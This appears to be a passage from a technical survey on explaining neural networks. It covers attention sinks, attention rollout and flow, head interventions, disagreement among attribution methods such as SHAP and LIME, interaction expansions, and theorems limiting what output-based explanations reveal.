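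Kobayashi and colleagues tried to recover pairs of corresponding German and English words, as marked by human annotators, from a translation model's attention. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the attention weights and 25.0% using the vector lengths. A standard word-alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. The lower error rate with the lengths suggests that they are closer to what the heads pass on, although agreement with the annotators does not prove that the model relied on those pairs.

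The attention sink in modern language models is similar to BERT's separator, and is usually the first token of the text. A head's softmax weights have to add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to move. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short value vectors for the first token.

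Experiments that change the softmax rule support this explanation. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that a variant that lets the weights add up to less than 1 reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that one-layer softmax models need sinks to do well on certain tasks. Models that used ReLU instead of softmax learned the same tasks without sinks.

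Tokens with short value vectors can still affect the output, though. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that the sink's small vector acts as a shared adjustment to most tokens, because most tokens attend to it. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model the sink's vectors tend to point against those of content tokens, partly cancelling them. Setting the sink's vectors to zero turned the outputs of some heads towards the content tokens' usual directions. Comparing only the vectors' lengths would miss this effect, because whether vectors cancel or reinforce each other depends on their directions.

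### Rollout and flow: combining attention across layers

Even a perfect account of one attention head covers only one step of the transformer's computation. By the upper layers, each position contains a mixture of information from many tokens, so a late layer's attention map doesn't show which input words the information came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the information back to the input by combining the attention maps from all layers.

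Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer into one matrix of weights, A. It then replaces A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix, to allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's content forward. Finally, it multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from an input token to a later position.

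Suppose a two-layer model reads three tokens. In the first layer, the second token attends only to the first. In the second layer, the third token attends only to the second. The other tokens in each layer attend only to themselves. The second layer's attention map shows that the third token draws on the second, but not that the first contributed. Rollout traces the third token's final content back to the three inputs in shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Flow gives each input a score of 0.5, because the smallest capacity along each route is 0.5. Flow scores are not shares, so they need not add up to 1.

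Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and recorded how much the prediction changed. The last layer's raw attention had a correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The gain did not carry over to DistilBERT, a larger model, when it classified the sentiment of sentences. There the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In the small model, the correlation with gradients was 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

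Rollout's assumptions may explain the difference. Its fixed half-and-half split implies that each position keeps at least half of its original content after one layer. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate the real share in BERT and found a median of 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. If attention were spread evenly over one of their typical 58-word-piece sentences, rollout would give a final share below 2%. Gradient and rollout shares are not quite the same quantity, but the comparison suggests that no single split fits every layer.

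Rollout also has the same omissions as the attention maps it multiplies. It treats attention to a sink as a real transfer of information, and it cannot represent cancellation or anything an MLP layer does. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods favour early tokens in models where tokens can attend only backwards. Most current language models work this way, and their sinks at the first token must make the bias worse.

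Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, identify a further problem. Each row of the rollout matrix lists where one position's content came from. They measure the largest difference between any two rows by

κ = ½ × max Σ |R(i, j) − R(k, j)|

where the sum runs over the sources j, and the maximum is over pairs of rows i and k. When κ is close to zero, all the rows are nearly the same, so rollout gives almost the same answer whichever position a researcher asks about. In their transformers, which predict people's ages from blood and metabolic measurements, κ fell with depth. The rankings agreed with SHAP on some of the top variables but only weakly overall. Biccari and colleagues still use rollout to study how attention spreads through a network, but they say that it should not count as a faithful attribution of the output.

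Like averaging attribution scores, rollout combines explanations of one kind, and multiplying more attention maps can't supply facts that none of them contains.

### Intervening on heads

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a simple example of why attention weights cannot show whether attention mattered. The researchers told a model not to use a certain word and compared cases where it obeyed with cases where it didn't. When the model was strongly inclined to say the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. The difference in outcome came from something else, although averaging over heads could hide a few that behaved differently.

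To find out whether a head matters, researchers can remove it, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure the effect on performance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this practice replaced looking at attention maps. When Paul Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time in 2019, they found that most contributed little, and that a head's average attention weight was a poor guide to its importance. Similar experiments helped researchers find the heads that a small language model uses to pick the right name in sentences about two people.

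Removing heads has its own weaknesses. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant, even though removing both could severely harm the network's performance. Later heads may also compensate for a missing one. A network without one of its heads may produce activations that never occur in normal use, so some of the damage can be a side effect of the experiment. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zeros reduces that risk. Even a clean result shows only that a head matters, not why it attended where it did.

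### Explaining the scores themselves

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address that question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features. Many features stand for something a person can name, such as "correct answer". They are internal to the model, unlike the input features that SHAP scores.

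The method works because the score before softmax is a product of two residual-stream vectors. Leaving aside scaling and normalisation, a token with vector x attends to a token with vector y with a score of xᵀMy, where M combines the head's query and key matrices. If x is a sum of features aᵢuᵢ and y a sum of features bⱼuⱼ, then

score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × (uᵢᵀ M uⱼ) + terms for the bias and error

where the sum runs over every pair of features, one from each token. Each term states how much one pair raised or lowered the score. The error terms cover whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

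To find out what the attention was for, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to the effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t:

contribution = aₛ × aₜ × (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × attention weight

The a's are the strengths of the two features, the v's are their directions, and V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The attention weight is now one of several factors, along with what the head moved and which later feature it contributed to.

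Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases information from "banana" influenced the answer, but different attention heads carried it. "Concordance heads" attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance heads" did so when they didn't. The researchers then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the input to those heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In this case choosing where to attend was a central step in the model's decision, but the researchers needed the features and the intervention, as well as the attention map, to show this.

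Another prompt mentioned Aunt Sally and later ended with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model correctly continued with "Sally". When the researchers removed a "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model suggested generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

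The method explains scores better than weights, because a position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. With two tokens, a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.88 if the other score is 1, but only 0.12 if the other score is 5. Researchers can examine the other positions' scores in the same way, but they have to find the important ones by hand. To make the calculation manageable, Kamath and colleagues also stopped treating the effects that pass through MLP layers as linear, so what they find there may hold only for the particular prompt.

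The error terms can also hide important steps. When the model was given three options for the year the Second World War ended, heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's choice. But the researchers could not trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the information arriving from other tokens.

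## What is gained by combining several post-hoc explanations?

Feature attributions, counterfactuals and attention maps all leave out much of what a network does, but they leave out different things, so researchers try to fill the gaps by combining several explanations, mainly in three ways. Averaging the scores that different methods give for one input can produce steadier scores. Merging explanations of many inputs into general rules produces a simpler model that imitates the network. Adding terms for features that act in combination can sometimes produce a functional account. But explanations of the same output often conflict, and the value of combining them depends on why they conflict.

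### How often attribution methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought that score sizes could not be compared between methods. They considered two methods to disagree when the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

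The researchers then compared six methods on models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input) and gradient × input (which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value). One neural network sorted criminal defendants into low and high risk using seven features. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these features were negatively correlated for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words.

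Agreement on images depended on whether the methods scored whole segments of a picture or single pixels. The rankings from LIME and SHAP, which scored segments, had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, was 0.001.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, also finds that SHAP and LIME partly agree. They shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but their rankings of those eight had a correlation of only 0.43, which could be due to chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

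Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation is most useful when it reveals something unexpected, such as that a wolf detector relies on snow.

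### Why they disagree

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove that eight common methods can all be described as approximating the network f around an input x with a linear function g. Each method chooses the g that minimises

E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change, and E is the average over all the changes. The methods differ in which changes they consider and what g has to match:

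| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Tiny random changes to every feature | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes to every feature | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling all features down together | Slope |
| LIME | Switching off random sets of features, with small changes counting most | Output |
| SHAP | Switching off random sets of features, weighted by the Shapley formula | Output |

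If the network isn't linear, no linear explanation can be accurate everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that any explanation that works well in one neighbourhood fails in some other. Its error there is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear approximation to the whole network.

They also tested the methods on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Setting those features to zero favored LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, whereas adding random noise to them favored gradients and SmoothGrad. The choice of faithfulness test therefore partly determines which method scores best.

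Even two exact explanations can disagree. Consider the simpler bank that uses the score ½ × income − debt, and a customer who earns 80 and owes 30. The gradients are ½ for income and −1 for debt, so debt ranks first. Gradient × input gives 40 for income and −30 for debt, so income ranks first. Both are correct, because the gradients show what another thousand euros of either would do, while the products show how much each contributes compared with having no income and no debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that for this reason it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. They propose a checklist for reporting the assumptions behind each attribution. That would help readers tell whether two methods give different answers for the same quantity or estimate different quantities.

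Explanations can also disagree because they describe different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP scores for models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of these comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. Each ranking can be right about its own model, so an auditor who averaged them could end up with a description of neither.

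### Averaging across methods

In 2019 Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the scores that different methods give to each feature. In a variant, they divided the average by the standard deviation across methods, so that features on which the methods disagree count for less. Averaging helps if the methods make different mistakes that partly cancel. Decker and colleagues give an identity that shows exactly how much it helps. If the methods' scores are φ₁, φ₂ and so on, their weights ωᵢ add up to 1, φ̄ is the weighted average and t is the target, then

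‖φ̄ − t‖² = Σ ωᵢ ‖φᵢ − t‖² − Σ ωᵢ ‖φᵢ − φ̄‖²

In words, the error of the average equals the average error minus the spread among the explanations. Suppose one method gives two features the scores (1, 0), another gives them (0, 1), and both methods have equal weight. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the result depends on the target:

| Target | First method's error | Second method's error | Average error | Spread | Error of the average |
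|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging removes the error completely for the first target but does worse than the first method alone for the second. The identity guarantees only that the average is at least as good as a typical method. If all the methods make the same mistake, the spread is zero and averaging does not help.

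Real image classifiers have no known target, so Decker and colleagues choose weights that improve measurable properties, such as infidelity (the squared error in predicted output changes) and sensitivity (how much the scores change when the input changes slightly). For each image, a program finds the weights that minimise the chosen measure on 50 random perturbations, and the researchers then test those weights on 200 new perturbations. Because the program can put all the weight on one method, the best weights can't do worse than the best single method on that measure, apart from sampling error.

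They tested this on 500 photographs with up to seven gradient-based methods. The table shows average sensitivity, where lower is steadier:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights optimised for steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 |

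The optimised weights beat every individual method on all five networks, while the plain average did so on only one. The program had optimised the weights for this measure, but they also came first on all five networks for a measure it had not optimised, the largest change in scores. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), who combine feature rankings in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, assume that a combination can be no more robust than its most robust member, which is false at least for Decker's measures.

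However, steadiness is a weak reason to trust an explanation. A map that was the same for every input would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. The steadiest single method on the first three networks was guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

The results for infidelity are more relevant to whether the scores describe the model. In a second experiment, combined scores with weights optimised for this measure had lower infidelity than any individual method on all five networks. On ResNet18, for example, infidelity was 2.60, compared with 2.92 for the best individual method. But the combined scores were still only a rough guide to how the networks respond, with a correlation between predicted and actual changes in output of 0.28 to 0.48, depending on the network.

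The best weight for most methods ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the image, so the experiment doesn't provide a mixture that users could apply without optimising it again.

Even a careful average of two methods that measure different things may measure neither. For the customer who earns 80 and owes 30 (in thousands of euros), we can scale the absolute values of each method's scores to add up to 1. Income's share is then 0.33 with gradients and 0.57 with gradient × input. The average, 0.45, measures neither the effect of an extra thousand euros of income nor the contribution of the whole income.

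### Merging explanations of many inputs

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation needs additional information to be useful, because it can reveal so little about other inputs. Explanations of many other inputs are a natural source of that information.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, includes a simple way to collect explanations, called submodular pick. The method explains the model's predictions for many inputs and works out which features matter most across all of them. It then selects a few inputs, one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most coverage of the important features. The reader gets a well-chosen sample of explanations but still has to generalise from it.

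Other methods do the generalising automatically. GLocalX, which Mattia Setzu and colleagues published in 2021, starts with if-then rules for individual inputs and repeatedly merges similar ones, balancing agreement with the model against simplicity. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) describe a method that can start from LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients in *CFIRE*. For each class that the network can predict, the program:

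1. computes attributions for a sample of inputs and keeps the features that matter for each one;
2. finds sets of features that are often important together;
3. draws the smallest box, meaning a range for each feature in the set, around the inputs that share those features;
4. splits the box if it contains too many inputs that the network puts in another class;
5. selects a small number of boxes that together cover the sample.

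The program can repeat this with each attribution method and keep the most accurate rules. This is a practical response to disagreement between the methods, because checking a rule against the network's decisions is much easier than checking a list of scores.

For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, CFIRE produced two rules. The first predicts no donation if a person has given between 250 and 4,250 cubic centimetres in total. The second predicts a donation if the person last gave one to four months ago and has given between 1,250 and 8,500 cubic centimetres in total. When a rule applied, it matched the network 93% of the time. But someone who last gave ten months ago and has given 5,000 in total matches neither rule. If someone matches both, such as a person who last gave three months ago and has given 2,000 in total, CFIRE uses the more accurate rule.

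Müller and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets, with 50 networks for each. They compared it with Anchors, a method from LIME's developers that searches for a rule around each input and can then select a set of these rules. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the networks, which fall both when a rule is wrong and when no rule applies. The number of boxes is in brackets:

| Task | CFIRE | Anchors, similar number of boxes | Anchors, no limit |
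|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.86 (14) | 0.56 (14) | 0.89 (68) |
| Spam | 0.87 (9) | 0.45 (9) | 0.76 (22) |
| Wine varieties | 0.66 (4) | 0.50 (4) | 0.87 (10) |

Without a limit, Anchors did better than CFIRE on 8 of the 14 datasets, usually with many more boxes. CFIRE's coverage was a particular problem on the wine data. Its rules had a precision of 0.85 there, so its lower F1 score of 0.66 is probably due mostly to wines that no rule covered.

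Müller and colleagues call a set of rules complete if it has at least one rule for every class and is more precise than chance. On the credit data, CFIRE produced a complete set for all 50 networks, while Anchors with the same number of boxes produced one for none of them. This requirement is useful, but a set of rules can meet it and still give no answer or the wrong one for many inputs.

Merging produces a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the network's decisions with some errors. The surrogate's form can also hide the network's own rule. For applicants with at least three years at their address, the loan network refuses a loan when debt exceeds half of income by more than 10. On a chart of debt against income, this boundary is a sloping line, but CFIRE's boxes have only horizontal and vertical sides. CFIRE could approximate the line with a staircase of boxes. Adding more boxes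 would reduce the error, but the rules would get longer and still not contain the simple comparison that the network makes.

### Adding interactions

When SHAP compared the refused loan applicant with the successful one who earns 60, owes 10 and has five years at the same address, its scores hid the fact that debt and income mattered only in combination. An interaction expansion keeps that information by giving a separate term to every set of features. If v(S) is the network's output when the features in S have her values and the rest have the other person's, the Möbius term for S is

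m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

where the sum runs over every set L contained in S, including the empty set and S itself. The formula subtracts everything that smaller sets already explain. With three features there are eight sets:

| Features set to her values | v | m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Debt | 10 | 0 |
| Income | 10 | 0 |
| Residence | 6 | −4 |
| Debt and income | 2 | −8 |
| Debt and residence | 6 | 0 |
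| Income and residence | 6 | 0 |
| All three | −2 | 0 |

The terms add up to 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, her actual score. SHAP divides each term equally among the features in its set, which is how the −8 became −4 for debt and −4 for income.

Disagreement between methods can reveal interactions between features. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature's pure effect, measured while the other features keep their comparison values, from its full effect, measured when the others already have the applicant's values. The applicant's debt has a pure effect of −0, a full effect of −8 and a SHAP score of −4. Averaging the three only gives the SHAP score again, but comparing the pure and full effects is more useful. They differ by 8 for debt and for income but not at all for residence, so debt and income must interact. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two such methods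 fill in absent features in the same way, any difference between their scores comes entirely from interactions.

Their program then divides the inputs into regions where the methods agree. In the loan network, one such region contains everyone who earns less than 50, owes more than 25 and has lived at the same address for less than three years. Debt always exceeds half of income there, so the score is linear and the three kinds of effect coincide. The regions' boundaries also show roughly where the network's behaviour changes, which attribution scores do not.

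*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) links ordinary attributions to the full expansion through a series called n-Shapley values. With n = 1 these are the usual Shapley values, and with n = 2 they also include terms for pairs of features. When n equals the number of features, every interaction has its own term. The terms add up to the prediction for every n, so readers can't tell from the sum how many interactions have been merged into the terms of a shorter list.

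The eight terms for the loan applicant cover only mixtures of her features and the other person's. To cover every applicant, each term has to be a function instead of a number. The functional ANOVA expansion, which Herbinger and colleagues use as their starting point, has the form

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

and continues up to a term for all the features together. To find the term for a set of features, we average the output over the other features and subtract the terms for all smaller sets. The standard version assumes that the features are statistically independent.

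For the loan network, this expansion consists of a constant, a curve for each of the three features, and a surface for debt and income together. All the other terms are zero, because residence adds to the score independently of debt and income. The sum gives every applicant's exact score, so it reproduces the bend at half of income that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients left out. It is therefore a functional account of the network.

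Most networks have too many features for a full expansion. An expansion over d features has 2^d terms, which is 1,024 for 10 features and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. When each feature is either present or absent, the number of terms equals the number of possible inputs, so the full expansion is no shorter than a table of all the outputs.

### When a few interactions are enough

The expansion becomes practical if most of its terms are zero or negligible. With 100 features, sets of up to three give only 166,751 terms. If only a few hundred of these matter, a program designed to use that fact can find them from far fewer outputs. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier method for computing interaction scores could not handle more than about 20 features, whereas SPEX can handle about 1,000. ProxySPEX also cites evidence that transformers tend to have few large terms.

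*SPEX* (2025) explains language models by deleting words from a text and recording how the output changes. It uses Fourier terms instead of Möbius terms. A Fourier term is an average of the outputs for all possible deletions, with a plus or minus sign on each output. The program chooses patterns of deletions that let it calculate sums of groups of these terms. If a group contains only one large term, a few more patterns are enough to identify it. The program then subtracts that term from the other sums, which may leave another group with only one large term.

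Fourier terms are also less sensitive to noise than Möbius terms. A Möbius term for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output is off by 0.01, the errors could add up to about 10. The error in a Fourier term can't exceed 0.01, because the term is an average.

A single neuron shows how much the choice of terms matters. Suppose it receives ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the amount by which their sum exceeds five, or 0 if it doesn't. Its Möbius expansion from an all-zero baseline has 386 non-zero terms. One of them is 70, although the neuron's output never exceeds 5, and the large terms mostly cancel. In the Fourier expansion, 56 terms (a constant and the terms for single inputs and pairs) account for about 96% of the variation in output across the 1,024 possible input combinations. But the Fourier expansion is sometimes longer. If a model outputs 1 when 20 particular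 words are all present and 0 otherwise, one Möbius term describes it exactly, while the Fourier expansion needs more than a million terms of equal size.

Researchers can check whether a short expansion is good enough by using it to predict the outputs for deletions that the program hasn't tried. If the predictions are accurate, the expansion is an approximate functional account of how the model responds to shortened versions of that text. For a contract, it might show that two clauses affect the model's answer only when both are present, but not how the model would respond to a clause that isn't in the contract.

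## Could enough output-based explanations reveal what happens inside?

Output-based explanations can sometimes add up to a functional account, as the interaction expansion did for the loan network. A mechanistic account is harder to reach from outputs, because the loan network and its rewired version gave every applicant the same score. The exclusive-or function is small enough to show where the difficulty arises. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

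### Three networks for exclusive-or

Suppose an auditor wants to explain why a network outputs 0 for the input (1, 1), and uses (0, 0) as the baseline. The baseline output is also 0, so under the sum property the two scores must add up to 0. Many methods, including SHAP, also give equal scores to features with interchangeable roles, a property called symmetry. Both scores must therefore be 0. In SHAP's case, changing an input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if that input is changed first and lowers it by 1 if it is changed second, which averages to 0. Averaging the scores from any number of methods with these properties still gives (0, 0). A network that ignored its inputs and always output 0 would get the same scores.

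The interaction expansion does much better. Its terms are 1 for each input and −2 for the pair, so the output is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. This is a functional account for all four inputs, but it fits at least three different networks:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

C = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + x₂

Network A adds up the inputs and subtracts twice the amount by which the total exceeds 1. Network B has one neuron for each direction in which the inputs can differ. Network C has a single neuron, and its inputs also feed directly into the output.

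| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), after deleting ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | no such neuron | 0 | −1 |

If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the four original queries don't determine the function. A fifth query at (0.5, 0.5) distinguishes A from the other two networks. So does the gradient at (0.2, 0.6), which is (1, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B and C. But no query can distinguish B from C, because both output |x₁ − x₂| for every input. An auditor could collect every output, counterfactual and gradient and still not know which of the two networks produced them, but could find out by deleting one neuron.

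Some attribution methods are designed to ignore differences in how networks compute the same output. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes a rule called implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It requires two networks with the same output for every input to get identical attributions, however differently they are built. This is sensible if the aim is to divide credit among the inputs, since x₁ and x₂ influence the output of B and C in the same way. But no collection of such attributions, however large, can contain evidence about which network is which.

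The example shows two separate problems. A limited set of queries may not determine which function a network computes, and even knowing the whole function may not reveal how the network computes it. Behavioural interpretability, as Barez and colleagues define it, studies a model through its inputs and outputs on a finite test set, so it has both problems.

### What one explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues address the problem of limited queries by asking how far an explanation narrows down the functions a model could be computing. They start with every function the auditor considers possible, such as all decision trees or all differentiable functions. They keep the functions that give the observed output for the input in question, then only those that would also get the same explanation. An explanation is informative if the set of functions is less complex after this last step than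 before it.

Their measure of a set's complexity, called Rademacher complexity, is how well the set can fit random labels. We draw n inputs, flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and look for the function in the set F that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is its average agreement over many repetitions:

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one function has a complexity of 0.

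Suppose an auditor knows that a function of two binary variables takes values between −1 and 1 and outputs 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) could be anything in that range, so some possible function fits any pair of ±1 labels at those two points, and the complexity there is 1. If both variables have SHAP scores of 0 at (1, 1), the two unknown values must be equal. A function with equal values can fit the labels perfectly when they match, but its average agreement with them is 0 when they differ. Random labels match half the time, so the complexity falls to ½. The explanation narrows the possibilities, but the function could still be exclusive-or or the constant 0.

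Whether explanations are informative about larger models depends on what the auditor already knows:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor rule with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
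| Counterfactual from a local search | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the output changes at a limited rate and the explanation includes the new output |

The proof for gradients starts with the differentiable function that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around the explained input, so that its gradient at that input matches the explanation. The region can be made small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the function still fits the labels as well as before. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out some functions, but the remaining ones can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

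The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's outputs across the whole dataset. But the scores for one input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. If the features are continuous, almost no other inputs share an exact value, so a deep enough tree can output almost anything for the rest. The same is true of additive models whose components are deep trees. SHAP correctly recovers each component's contribution for the explained customer, but this reveals little about the component's value for other customers.

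A developer can also make an explanation informative by adding a guarantee. A gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius within which gradients change slowly, as long as the function's gradients are limited in size. A rule without exceptions is informative even about trees of unlimited depth, because it gives the decision for every input in a region. A counterfactual is also informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision, because every closer input must get the original decision. Most software can't guarantee this, because it only searches nearby for some input with a different decision.

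These theorems are most relevant to an auditor who knows almost nothing about the model. A trained network of known size can't compute every differentiable function, and Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so their conditions are achievable. Their definition also counts even a slight reduction in complexity. When gradients can't change at all, a single gradient reveals a whole linear function. It reveals less as gradients are allowed to change faster, until it reveals almost nothing, and the theorems don't show at what point it stops being useful.

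### Attributions that fit opposite behaviour

Users of attributions often want to know something more specific, such as whether a higher income would raise their score. They may not be able to tell from the attributions. Network A's attributions at (1, 1) are (0, 0), but a slight decrease in either input raises the output by the same amount. Reversing the sign of both its terms gives a network with the same attributions, but a slight decrease in either input then lowers the output.

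Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods that have the sum property and are linear, meaning that in an additive model each feature's score depends only on that feature's own part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

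- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the explained input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour.
- The baseline includes some inputs outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Under these assumptions, for any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. The construction leaves the function alone near the input and adjusts it further away until the total change from the baseline gives the required score. Suppose a user relies on the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Specificity is the user's worst-case probability of being right when it rises, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of being right when it falls. The theorem gives

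specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than flipping a coin.

The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages. For simple functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random value of a, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under their chosen baseline. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the model's response and whether the response was unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

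The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, at least for questions about small changes. The failure comes from using a score that describes the whole difference from a baseline to infer the slope at one point. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for this purpose when the changes are small enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to a full interaction expansion.

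### Many explanations together

Günther and colleagues say that their negative results extend to any number of explanations, because a set of uninformative explanations is also uninformative. That doesn't follow from their definition alone. Two explanations could each leave a set of functions as complex as the original set, yet very few functions might belong to both. But their proof for gradients does extend to any number of gradients. Even if an auditor has a thousand, a differentiable function can match each one within a tiny region around the point where it was measured and behave in any way elsewhere.

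That argument covers any number of explanations because it allows the function to be as complicated as necessary. For simpler functions, the number should matter. Günther and colleagues expect that enough explanations would reveal, for example, whether a model uses a discriminatory feature, but they leave the question of how many are needed to future work.

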